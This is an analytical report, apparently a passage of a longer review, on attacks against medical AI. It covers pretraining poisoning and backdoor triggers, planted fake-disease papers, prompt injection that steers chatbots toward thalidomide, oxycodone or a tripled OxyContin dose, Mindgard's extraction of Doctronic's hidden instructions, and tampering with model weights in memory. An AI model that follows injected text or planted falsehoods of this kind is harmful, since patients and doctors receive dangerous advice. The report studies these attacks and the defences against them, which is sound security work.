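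With 250 documents, models of all four sizes learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally without it, but none did so reliably with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training set and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

This backdoor made models produce gibberish, not medical falsehoods. Users can see that a chatbot producing gibberish is broken, so the effect is closer to an outage than to bad advice. The attacker would also have to get the trigger phrase into the conversation. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a raw model into a helpful assistant. In a related experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour. Anthropic describes the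 behaviours in the study as low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

### Share or count

Earlier researchers had measured poisoned text as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that 0.1% was enough for three of four attacks to survive post-training, and that 0.001% was enough for the gibberish attack. An attacker needs more text to poison a larger training set if success depends on the poison's share of the data, but not if it depends on the number of poisoned documents.

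The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, less than half the million in the NYU example. But a made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so no other text contradicts it. A false claim about a common drug competes with every accurate page about that drug, and a larger training set will usually contain more of those pages. For false medical facts, the best measure of an attack's size is probably the share of text on that topic that is poisoned. Training data about a rare disease, with only a few hundred pages, would then be much easier to poison than data about a common one. This is an inference from how the attacks differ, and neither study tested it.

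In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted opinions, which is closer to planting false medical information. They trained models of five sizes on text that included claims favouring one brand over a rival, such as Pfizer's vaccine over Moderna's. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted brand than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table shows the results when 0.001% of the training tokens were poisoned. The token counts follow from the researchers' rule of about 40 training tokens per parameter.

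| Model size (parameters) | Poisoned tokens, approximate | Shift toward the planted brand before post-training | Shift after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 26,000 | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 150 million | 60,000 | 4.7 points | 3.1 points |
| 260 million | 104,000 | 6.5 points | 4.2 points |
| 709 million | 284,000 | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 1.3 billion | 520,000 | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |

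Every row had the same share of poisoned tokens, but the effect before post-training almost quadrupled, which is hard to explain if only the share matters. The largest model was trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest, which fits the view that count matters, although larger models may also learn more from each example. After post-training on clean data, most of the effect disappeared in the two largest models. This is only mildly reassuring, because these models are tiny by current standards and a preference for one brand is not the same as a false fact.

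More complicated behaviour requires more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made an AI agent run a command chosen by the attacker, and it survived clean post-training. When the researchers poisoned 0.1% of the training data, a model with 4 billion parameters ran the command on 20.0% of test prompts containing the trigger. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment, the figure was 1.4%. A prompt counted as a success if the model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts, so both figures overstate how often a single attempt would succeed. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to a very simple backdoor, not to poisoning in general.

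Clean data can sometimes help poisoning work. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found this in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* treats fine-tuning as a separate danger for medical chatbots. In *Homeopathic Learning*, the training was meant to make a model answer in German only when the user was called Michael. Across a wide range of poisoning levels, models learned this only if the training set also contained clean examples. But when there were few poisoned examples, too much clean data weakened the effect. One model trained with 100,000 clean examples learned the behavior from 500 poisoned ones but not from 400.

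The share of training data that is poisoned is the more natural measure for a general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that a model's ability to predict clean text worsened roughly as a power of that share. The number of poisoned documents is the better guide for a simple backdoor with a unique trigger. A false medical claim probably falls between these two cases.

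### Getting false text into the data

All these doses refer to text that the developer used for training, and much of what an attacker publishes would never be used. Graf and colleagues estimated how likely comments posted under articles and blog posts are to reach the training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages sampled from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of the web. When they inserted comments into saved copies of such pages, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those also passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%.

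At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would have to try about 190,000 web pages, which automated software could do. Planting a million tokens of medical misinformation would be much harder. The test comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so the attacker would need about 20,000 surviving comments and 15 million attempts. An attacker who published full articles on their own website would need far fewer pages, but would still depend on the developer collecting and keeping them. Anthropic regards getting documents into the training data as the main obstacle for attackers, more than the number of documents needed. The estimate comes from one set of filters, and other developers' filters may be stricter or looser.

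Hospital employees may be able to poison training data more directly than outsiders. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*) considers insiders such as radiology technicians and records staff, who add data as part of their jobs. The analysis covers image classifiers, language models, scheduling agents and federated learning, in which several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. It combines published experiments with hypothetical scenarios, which deserve much less weight as evidence.

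In a review of 41 studies, 100 to 500 poisoned samples were typically enough for an attack to succeed at least 60% of the time. Abtahi lists the results beside clinical uses such as diagnosis and documentation, but most of the experiments used general material, including everyday photographs, standard language data and simulated environments. The experiments show that the types of model used in health care can be poisoned, but they are weaker evidence about any particular medical product.

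The eight scenarios are hypothetical. In one, an attacker recruits hundreds of people to visit clinics with scripted symptoms. An AI note-taker records the visits, and the hospital later trains its diagnostic models on the records. Abtahi states that this attack has no precedent and gives it a low confidence rating. Two other scenarios also have low ratings, and the remaining five have medium ones. The estimate that a hospital would often need 6 to 12 months to notice an attack is expert judgement, since there were no documented attacks to time. Abtahi adds that attacks are harder to detect in practice because hospitals often avoid searching for suspicious patterns across patients' records, for fear of breaking privacy law.

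### Poisoning what a model looks up

If a chatbot searches the web or a document library before it answers, an attacker can skip the training data and publish a page that the search is likely to find. A single false page may be enough, and it can take effect as soon as the search tool finds it, though it stops working when someone removes it. A company could use the same method to promote its products. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that for systems already in use, attacks on retrieved material are often more pressing than poisoned training data, although its main concern is hidden instructions rather than false facts.

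In the best-known test of false medical sources, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in fake preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Smithsonian Magazine reports that in 2025 ChatGPT might suggest bixonimania to a user who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids, and link it to computer screens. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on a nursing website, reports that three researchers in India also cited the preprints as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. The journal retracted their paper after the hoax came to light.

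Chatbots also accept invented diseases that nobody has planted online. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes an experiment in which researchers wrote fictional patient cases, each containing one made-up disease, symptom or test. The chatbots often repeated the made-up term and confidently explained it. So if a chatbot describes bixonimania to a user who asked about it by name, that is weak evidence that the fake papers influenced it. The evidence is much stronger if the chatbot suggests the name when given only symptoms, because the name can only have come from the planted material or something written about it, which the chatbot could have seen in training or found in a search.

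The bixonimania test shows that false papers can influence the health advice a public chatbot gives, and that peer review can fail to stop them. It does not show that a patient was harmed. Someone who accepted the diagnosis might leave an eye infection untreated, but a user can also ignore the suggestion or see a doctor. The test was also easy for an attacker because no genuine medical source discusses bixonimania, so none contradicts the fake papers. A false dose for a common drug would be more dangerous, but many correct sources would contradict it.

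### Checking facts and sources

Alber and colleagues proposed checking what a model writes against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of known relationships between medical terms, such as which drug treats which disease. The system flags any answer that asserts a relationship the graph does not support. The check works with any language model, and NYU Langone reports that it runs on consumer hardware in near real time. In the researchers' simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

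The check also raised false alarms. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Since the check caught 91.9% of harmful content, this score implies that about one alarm in five was false. As with fake X-rays, the proportion of false alarms would be much higher where real cases are rare. If half of the test passages were harmful, the check must have flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. In a chatbot with one harmful answer in 100, the same error rates would produce about 24 false alarms for each harmful answer caught. The check could still be useful if an alarm only prompted the chatbot to look for a better source, but an alarm would be a poor reason to block an answer.

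Checking claims against a knowledge graph should easily catch an invented disease such as bixonimania, because the graph would have no entry for it. The check is likely to work less well for claims whose truth depends on the patient and for new findings not yet added to the graph.

Developers can also check where text comes from before they use it. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments from web pages before training, giving less weight to sites where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page over time to find recent additions. These measures can stop false claims that read like ordinary prose. Rewriting web text with an AI model, which some developers do to improve their data, is less effective. In Graf and colleagues' tests, it removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims.

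Source checks can also fail, because a rule that trusts scientific writing would have let in the bixonimania papers, which looked like research. For systems that retrieve documents, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends checking the origin of each one. A hospital could go further and restrict its chatbot to a library that its staff maintain, though the chatbot would then miss anything the staff had not added.

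Some defenses need no new data. In the Mount Sinai experiment, a one-line warning in the prompt sharply reduced the chatbots' errors about made-up terms. Abtahi proposes running several different models on the same case and asking a clinician to review their disagreements. This could reveal a falsehood that affected only one model, but models trained on the same web pages might all repeat the same falsehood. Nobody has validated the proposal in a clinic or worked out what it would cost.

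Repairing a poisoned model is harder than removing a false web page. When Tian and Rizoiu retrained their models on the correct capitals, the models gave the right answers again, but the decisions that depended on those answers did not fully recover. A developer who corrects a medical model by retraining it would have to retest its treatment recommendations as well as its factual answers.

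## Instructions injected into medical chatbots

An injected instruction can make a chatbot recommend a drug whatever the facts are, whereas a false web page can give it a wrong fact about the drug. The instruction takes effect as soon as the model reads it. The attacker only has to get text into a conversation, a patient's record or an image, and doesn't need access to the training data. Injected instructions have often worked in tests on medical questions.

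### Simulated patients

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, December 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated 216 conversations between a patient and a chatbot. They wrote 12 medical situations, such as a tension headache or nausea in pregnancy, and tested three small, cheap models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Each model went through each situation three times with an injection and three times without.

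In the third of each conversation's six turns, the patient asked for treatment, and a program added hidden text to the message before the model received it. In some situations the text used details of the patient's case to steer the model toward red ginseng or the opioid oxycodone. For the most dangerous recommendations, the text cited invented studies or guidelines.

In the next turn, the models recommended the unsafe treatment in 102 of 108 conversations with an injection (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without one. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini recommended it in every conversation with an injection, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in all but six of its 36. Three of those six concerned thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant patient, and the other three concerned oxycodone for a cough.

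The paper gives a success rate of 91.7%, or 33 of 36 conversations, for situations with extremely high potential for harm. But it lists five such situations, which makes 45 conversations. The paper appears to have swapped the figures for the two most dangerous groups. Recounting from the results for each situation gives 42 of 45 (93.3%) for the most dangerous group and 33 of 36 for the one below it. This hardly changes the conclusion, since the attacks succeeded at almost the same rate in both groups.

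The unsafe recommendation often persisted after the patient asked, in the fifth turn, whether the treatment was safe. It was still there in the sixth turn in 75 of the 108 conversations (69.4%). The rate was 86% for Gemini, 83% for GPT-4o-mini and 39% for Claude.

In October 2025 the researchers tried the thalidomide case on three leading models, this time changing the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. None of them recommended it without the injection. Five conversations per model is a very small test, because an attack that works half the time would still succeed in all five about once in every 32 such tests. But the results do show that these models could fail on a drug whose danger in pregnancy is extremely well known.

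This attack requires malicious code in the patient's browser, such as a bad extension. An attacker with that access could often rewrite the chatbot's answer on the screen without manipulating the model. Injection gives the attacker an advantage because the model invents a supporting explanation and can answer the patient's questions about it. But making the model more resistant to injection would not protect a patient whose browser an attacker controls.

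### Vaccines and a dangerous pair of drugs

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, describes experiments by Yang and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health and the University of Maryland. The researchers gave models summaries of about 200 real hospital patients' notes and asked whether each patient should have a COVID-19 vaccine and which drugs the patient needed. They injected instructions to argue against the vaccine, or to prescribe ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin, a combination that can cause serious bleeding.

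The researchers also fine-tuned copies of the models on harmful answers, so that the copies gave such answers without any injected text. The table shows how often three of the models made each recommendation.

| Model and recommendation | Unaltered model | With injected text | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, vaccine | 100% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o, vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | 20.4% |
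| Llama 3.3 70B, vaccine | 99.5% | 2.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4, ibuprofen with warfarin | 0.5% | 80.6% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o, ibuprofen with warfarin | 1.0% | 61.2% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ibuprofen with warfarin | 3.0% | 86.0% | 94.5% |

The drug results are clearer evidence than the vaccine results because each model almost never suggested the drug pair without an attack. Vaccine advice varied widely even without one, and an older model, Llama 2 70B, recommended the vaccine to only 8% of the same patients.

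The researchers had less success in changing GPT-4's vaccine advice with published case reports than with hospital notes. Their injection instructed the model to find complications in the patient's current condition, but many of the case reports described patients who had finished treatment.

The fine-tuned models passed ordinary medical tests. On one set of exam questions, GPT-4o scored 80.2% after training on the harmful prescriptions and 80.8% after training on the correct ones. But this attack needed far more bad data than the attacks on pretraining. For some tasks, the effect kept growing until about three-quarters of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. An outsider who slipped a few examples into someone else's training set would probably achieve little. The realistic attacker is someone who controls the whole set or offers an altered model for others to download.

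The prompt attack also requires a powerful position, because the attacker must be able to write or alter the hidden instructions of a chatbot built on a commercial model. If the attacker owns the chatbot, this is hardly prompt injection in the strict sense, since the owner has the authority to instruct the model, but the patient is still misled. The researchers recommend making all of a system's prompts visible to its users, which would expose this attack to anyone who read them.

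### Text hidden in cancer images

An attacker who can't change a chatbot's instructions can hide new ones in the material it examines. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues tested this in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025), using images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including liver scans, photographs of melanomas and microscope images of tissue. They asked four models to describe each image, then added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. The instruction was in the written question, in the image itself or in the previous image.

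| Model | Cancers missed without the instruction | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

These percentages are rough because they come from only 18 patients. The models missed many cancers even on the original images, so nobody should have relied on them for diagnosis.

Some of the added text was too faint or too small for a person to notice easily. This text worked about as well as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text was much less effective on the two Claude models. An attacker therefore sometimes has to choose between an instruction that the model will reliably follow and one that a radiologist won't see.

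Hospitals often receive images from outside practices on discs or through servers, and Clusmann and colleagues identify these as possible routes for an attack. Adding a line of text to an image takes much less skill than forging a tumour but, like faint noise, it deceives only the AI.

The researchers tried telling the model to behave ethically, having a second copy of the model check its answer for signs of tampering, and doing both. A second copy is a poor safeguard against hidden text if it reads the same text. Neither defence worked for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction reduced the attack's success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%.

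### The Doctronic case

Doctronic is a US company with a public chatbot that gives health advice and can refer users to a doctor for a video consultation. In January 2026 it also began renewing prescriptions in a Utah pilot, after the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy waived rules that would have prevented this. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes the process. A patient proves their identity on a website built for the pilot. The AI asks about their medical history and looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database. It can then renew the prescription or transfer the patient to one of the company's doctors.

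The same month, the security firm Mindgard attacked the public chatbot. Its report, *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*, describes how testers got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions and then to accept fake official notices as new medical guidance. One notice tripled the usual starting dose of OxyContin, a slow-release form of oxycodone, to 30 milligrams every 12 hours. An overdose can stop a person's breathing.

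The testers then posed as a man with chronic back pain and asked only for the standard dose. The chatbot wrote a summary recommending the tripled dose, in the format Doctronic sends to a doctor before a consultation. Nothing in the summary suggested that the patient had asked for an unusual amount, so a hurried doctor might have mistaken the tripled dose for an ordinary recommendation.

The false notices affected only the conversation in which the testers entered them. But Doctronic stores its summaries and adds them to the same user's later chats, so the tripled dose carried over into a new conversation. Mindgard also got the chatbot to spread false claims about vaccines and to recommend methamphetamine.

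According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot, while Utah's pilot runs separately under state supervision. The summary also did not authorise a prescription. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Axios that a licensed physician reviews every prescription outside Utah, and that all of the company's programmes exclude controlled drugs such as OxyContin, whatever a conversation or note contains. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the AI in the Utah pilot may not issue new prescriptions or change a patient's treatment. So even if the same false notice had worked there, the AI would not have been allowed to supply OxyContin, let alone at three times the dose.

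Mindgard argues that the method would work with any drug, which is plausible because nothing about the false notices depended on OxyContin. It also argues that doctors may trust a professional-looking summary, but this remains untested. Mindgard requested no prescriptions and, by its own account, did not interfere with any real consultation, so its results don't show whether a doctor would have accepted the dose.

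Mindgard sells AI security testing and gains from alarming results, while Doctronic and Utah both want the pilot to succeed. The facts both sides accept show that an outsider could corrupt the chatbot's medical advice and a document meant for a doctor, but no one demonstrated a way to obtain a drug or change a real patient's dose.

### What Utah did next

Mindgard sent Doctronic its findings on 23 January. Two days later, Doctronic's support desk marked the issue resolved. Mindgard replied that the flaws were still there and that it intended to publish them, and the support desk closed the ticket again. Mindgard published its report on 3 March. Pavelle told Axios that Doctronic takes security research seriously and runs its own adversarial tests, but Mindgard maintained that the flaws remained.

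In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged "potential vulnerabilities under adversarial usage". It concluded that the pilot's safeguards substantially limited the chance of harm to typical users and that hard stops (rules the AI cannot override) prevented the AI from supplying controlled drugs. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

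On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state, asking it to suspend the pilot and complaining that the board had learned of the agreement too late. Its main worry was medical rather than technical. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the board feared patients who didn't see a doctor could stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. The state refused, pointing out that a physician still had to approve every renewal. News From The States reports that the state kept the right to change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety targets.

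Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. That figure rises to 97% when it includes cases in which a second physician found the renewal appropriate. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to physicians, who considered it too cautious in nearly a third of them. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, and Utah has since begun an independent review. The figures describe ordinary patients and don't measure how the system would handle someone trying to deceive it.

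The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the second phase, the company will check a 10% sample of the AI's decisions. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) adds that during that phase, physicians will review decisions only after the AI has made them. The state and the medical board have set up a joint working group.

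Federal regulators have not intervened so far. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives would not tell ABC News whether they had sought the agency's permission.

*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that Utah added three more pilots in October 2026, one of which involves first prescriptions for acne. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic. The acne pilot lacks one of the protections that made the reply to Mindgard convincing. A renewal repeats a decision a doctor has already made, so software can compare it with the original prescription, but a first prescription has no earlier one to compare it with, and more depends on what the patient and the AI say to each other.

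### Who is attacking whom

Prompt injection covers very different situations, and success rates are of little use for judging risk unless we know who writes the injected text and who believes the chatbot's answer.

| Test | What the attacker controls | Who could receive the false advice |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Code in the patient's browser | The patient |
| *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* | The chatbot's hidden instructions or fine-tuning data | Any patient or doctor who uses it |
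| Clusmann and colleagues | The image or the accompanying message | The doctor |
| Mindgard | Only their own conversation | Themselves, or a doctor who reads the summary |

A user who feeds a chatbot a false rule knows that the resulting advice is false. They can still come to harm, for example by taking a dangerous dose that the chatbot seems to approve, but the injection has given them no new false belief. Mindgard suggests that someone could also prepare a conversation and leave it for a relative to use. That would be an attack on another person, although it requires access to the relative's device or account.

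The summary sent to a doctor is an intermediate case. The user writes the false guidance and receives the drug, but the doctor is deceived. Patients already lie to doctors to obtain opioids, and doctors know to watch for it. The chatbot makes the lie more credible because the request seems to come from a medical system instead of the patient.

Text that a third party plants in a medical document is more worrying, because neither the patient nor the doctor knows it is there. *MPIB* compares this route with injections in the user's own message across 13 models that anyone can download. Serious harm was less common with planted text for every model. For Qwen 2.5 72B, it occurred in 65.7% of direct attacks and 7.8% of attacks through a document. Meditron 70B, which had extra medical training, did much worse, at 94.0% and 53.1%, so medical training does not guarantee safety.

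The researchers tested the two routes with different questions, which may explain part of the gap. The benchmark's figures themselves are also likely too high. An AI model graded the answers, and the researchers counted an answer as harmful whenever its grade was unusable, which happened in about a quarter of cases. Every test of a planted document also assumed that the chatbot had already retrieved it. A real attacker would first have to get the document into the library and have the search select it.

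Many planted documents caused less serious errors. For Qwen 2.5 72B, 53.1% of these attacks led to at least moderate harm, nearly seven times the figure for serious harm. A company promoting its own product might be satisfied with less serious errors, because it only wants doctors to choose its drug over an equally suitable one.

### Are newer models harder to fool?

Newer models are not consistently better at resisting injection. In the experiments on vaccines and drug pairs, GPT-4o was somewhat harder to manipulate than GPT-4 on prescriptions, but Llama 3.3 was no safer than the Llama 2 models.

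Google's models show a clearer improvement. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 short clips of operations and other procedures, with questions such as whether there was bleeding or a needle in view. Injected text in the question reduced the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro from 74% to 26%, and that of its successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 80% to 45%. When false text appeared on the picture throughout the clip, the older model's accuracy was 22% and the newer one's was 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers occasionally included a warning that the text didn't match the video, which could help a surgeon more than a correct answer with no warning.

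Asking the models to reason step by step had mixed results. On clips that showed bleeding but had a caption denying it, this raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-VL from 42% to 67% but lowered that of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 50% to 37%. There were only ten such clips.

The false word on the mole photographs still misled leading models in April 2026. That result may not apply to injected instructions, because a model may be trained to ignore instructions from outsiders and still accept a label that looks like part of the patient's record. None of these experiments included the leading models of late 2026, so they can't show how well those models would do.

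### Persuasion gets past the filters

Most defences against prompt injection look for text that gives an order, but false text in a medical record can express an opinion instead. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) gives the example of a newborn exposed to HIV. An AI system recommended a preventive drug, but it switched to recommending that the parents be reassured after someone added a note that cited expert consensus and contained no command for a filter to find.

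The researchers added passages of this kind to 591 clinical exam questions and measured how often a correct answer changed to the wrong one the attacker wanted. Some of the systems used several copies of a model that discuss a case like a team of specialists, but the discussion gave little protection. With Llama 3.3, the attack succeeded in 60.9% of cases against one such team and in 52.2% against a single model. Every member reads the same false note, so most of them can make the same mistake and outvote the rest.

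Sakib and colleagues tested seven existing defences on the Llama team. A warning in the prompt made no difference. A version of the model trained to ignore injected instructions still failed in 54.7% of cases, and it answered far fewer questions correctly even when there was no attack. The best of the seven, a program that finds and removes suspicious passages, cut the attack's success rate to 23.9%.

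The researchers' own defence builds on a test they ran after a model had followed the false text. They asked the same model to compare that text with the patient's symptoms and test results, and it rejected the text 84% to 89% of the time. The model had the knowledge to recognise the error but did not apply it while answering the question.

The defence therefore makes the comparison a separate step. One model sorts the sentences in the record into findings, such as a temperature or a blood test, and judgements, such as a diagnosis or recommendation. If any judgement supports the system's decision, another model checks each one against the findings. The defence removes any judgements the findings don't support, and the system decides again. This reduced the attack's success rate to between 3.7% and 7.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on untouched records.

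The improvement was smaller when the systems had to write their own recommendations. On cases from *MPIB*, harmful answers fell from 27–33% to 12–20%. The method also relies on the findings being true. Someone who can add a false opinion to a record may also be able to add a false blood test result, which would probably be harder to catch because the defence treats test results as evidence.

Rewording the input is a simple defense that can disrupt an injection that depends on exact phrasing, but it leaves the meaning of a false recommendation intact. In the experiments on vaccines and drug pairs, having GPT-4o paraphrase the prompts cut the attack's success rate against GPT-4o by an average of 33 percentage points, but by only 6 points against Llama 3.3.

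### Looking inside the model

A chatbot's summary can look normal even when it leaves out a diagnosis. *What the model knows but does not say* describes an attempt to detect such omissions from a model's internal activity. The researchers hid text in hospital discharge letters, which made the model Gemma 3 write a reassuring summary that omitted the patient's diseases. A second program translated Gemma's internal activity into words, and another AI model checked the translation for signs of manipulation.

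This caught 49 of 50 attacks, while the same AI model caught only two when it read the finished summaries. Two physicians who assessed the summaries flagged almost none of them. A doctor who had the original letter would have a much better chance of noticing that a summary had left out a cancer, but people often ask for a summary to avoid reading the letter.

The check of internal activity had mixed results against another attack, which made Gemma recommend a particular blood pressure drug. In one version, Gemma's answers often cited a prescribing note as the reason. The check caught 39 of these 50 attacks, while checking the answers alone caught 12. A better-hidden version worked on all 50 letters, and the check caught only seven. When the researchers used this version on a Llama model, the check flagged the letters no more often than clean ones. To use the check, a hospital would also need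 access to the model's internal activity, which companies don't normally give customers of a commercial chatbot.

### Limits on what the system can do

Restricting what happens after the model answers is more dependable than filtering, because a fixed rule only has to recognise forbidden actions and not each new attack. Doctronic's ban on controlled drugs is an example of such a rule. If ordinary software checks each renewal against a fixed list before sending it to a pharmacy, it can block a forbidden drug whatever false guidance the model has read. Software can also protect the dose by copying it from the existing prescription.

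Such rules can't ensure that a permitted action is right for the patient. Fierce Healthcare reports that the Utah pilot covers 191 drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. An injection could in principle make the AI renew one of them for someone who has developed a dangerous side effect, and the drug and dose would both pass the check. A patient could cause the same error by lying about their symptoms, so the system also needs a person who can notice that something is wrong.

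While a physician approves every renewal, the physician has a chance to catch each improper one. Reviewing only a random sample would help find repeated attacks but do little to protect the first victim. With a 10% sample, a single improper renewal would have a 90% chance of escaping review. If an attacker obtained ten, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one was checked, but the patients might already have taken the drugs.

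When a chatbot only gives advice, the software has no action to block, but other safeguards may still apply. Thalidomide requires a prescription, so a doctor and a pharmacist would have to accept the chatbot's recommendation before a pregnant woman could take it. But a patient who already takes warfarin can buy ibuprofen without a prescription and take it the same day on a chatbot's advice, without any doctor knowing.

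## Changing a model while it runs

An attacker who controls a chatbot's server can make the chatbot give dangerous advice without adding text to any conversation. While the model is running, its weights are in the server's memory, and changing them there changes its answers. Unlike poisoning, this form of model tampering happens after the developer tests the model, so even a perfect test of the original would not reveal it.

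### The Eclypsium demonstration

The security company Eclypsium published an attack of this kind on 29 October 2026. The company's announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), names NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, as its partner in the work. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, by the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), describes two scenarios in which the researchers changed a model's weights remotely. In one, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay home instead of seeking medical care at once. In the other, it gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan.

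The usual security checks happen too early to catch such a change. An operator can check the signature on a model file, but the server then copies the weights into the memory of the host computer and its GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the calculation). Eclypsium's report, as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure and turn chatbots* (2026), describes "an integrity gap" between the checked file and the weights in memory that the model uses to produce answers.

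To use this gap, the attacker must control something with permission to write to that memory. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) lists several candidates from Eclypsium's report, including firmware (the software built into hardware), memory controllers and the small processors that administrators use to manage a server. The easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. An ordinary chatbot user has no such access, but a dishonest administrator or an intruder who has already broken deep into the operator's systems might. Eclypsium warns that states could use the method against chosen users.

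The attack can take less than a minute, according to Eclypsium. That presumably covers the change itself, not the break-in or the work of deciding which weights to change. Eclypsium does not name the model or say how often it gave the dangerous advice, so it is unclear whether the model failed on chest pain in general or only on one wording of the question, and whether its other answers got worse.

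A user would have little reason to suspect anything, because the app looks the same and the model writes as fluently as before. The operator could miss the change too, since the file on disk is intact and still passes its signature check. Such an attack is particularly dangerous when the subject is chest pain, because a heart attack needs treatment within hours and no doctor reviews the advice before it reaches the patient. The patient here was part of a test scenario, and nobody was harmed.

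An NVIDIA spokesperson replied that the industry already knew about such hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access protections effectively block this route. This is consistent with Eclypsium's account, which assumes an attacker who already has enough privileges to write to the memory. The risk depends on how many operators have the protections and switch them on, and neither company gave a figure. Both also have a commercial interest, since Eclypsium sells protection for AI servers and NVIDIA sells the hardware. Two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings, which Eclypsium says also apply to other makers' hardware.

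Attackers could also get in through ordinary software. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) describes an attack by a malicious module written in Python, the programming language behind much AI software. The module rewrote weights in GPU memory with a technique designed to edit individual facts in a model. According to the two researchers, security tools that watch only the computer's main processor miss this kind of attack. Their company, Stealthium, sells a tool that detects it. Developers routinely install modules that other people have written, so this route may be easier than compromising firmware.

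A change made only in memory disappears when the server reloads the model from a clean file, but some attacks last longer. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that researchers used a serious flaw in NVIDIA's NemoClaw software to reach Ollama, a program that runs models on a user's own machine, and persistently alter a model's behaviour. NVIDIA patched the flaw in August 2026.

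### What one flipped bit can do

Attackers can sometimes change a weight without permission to write to memory, by exploiting a physical fault in the memory chips. The fault flips single bits, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The damage depends on which bit flips.

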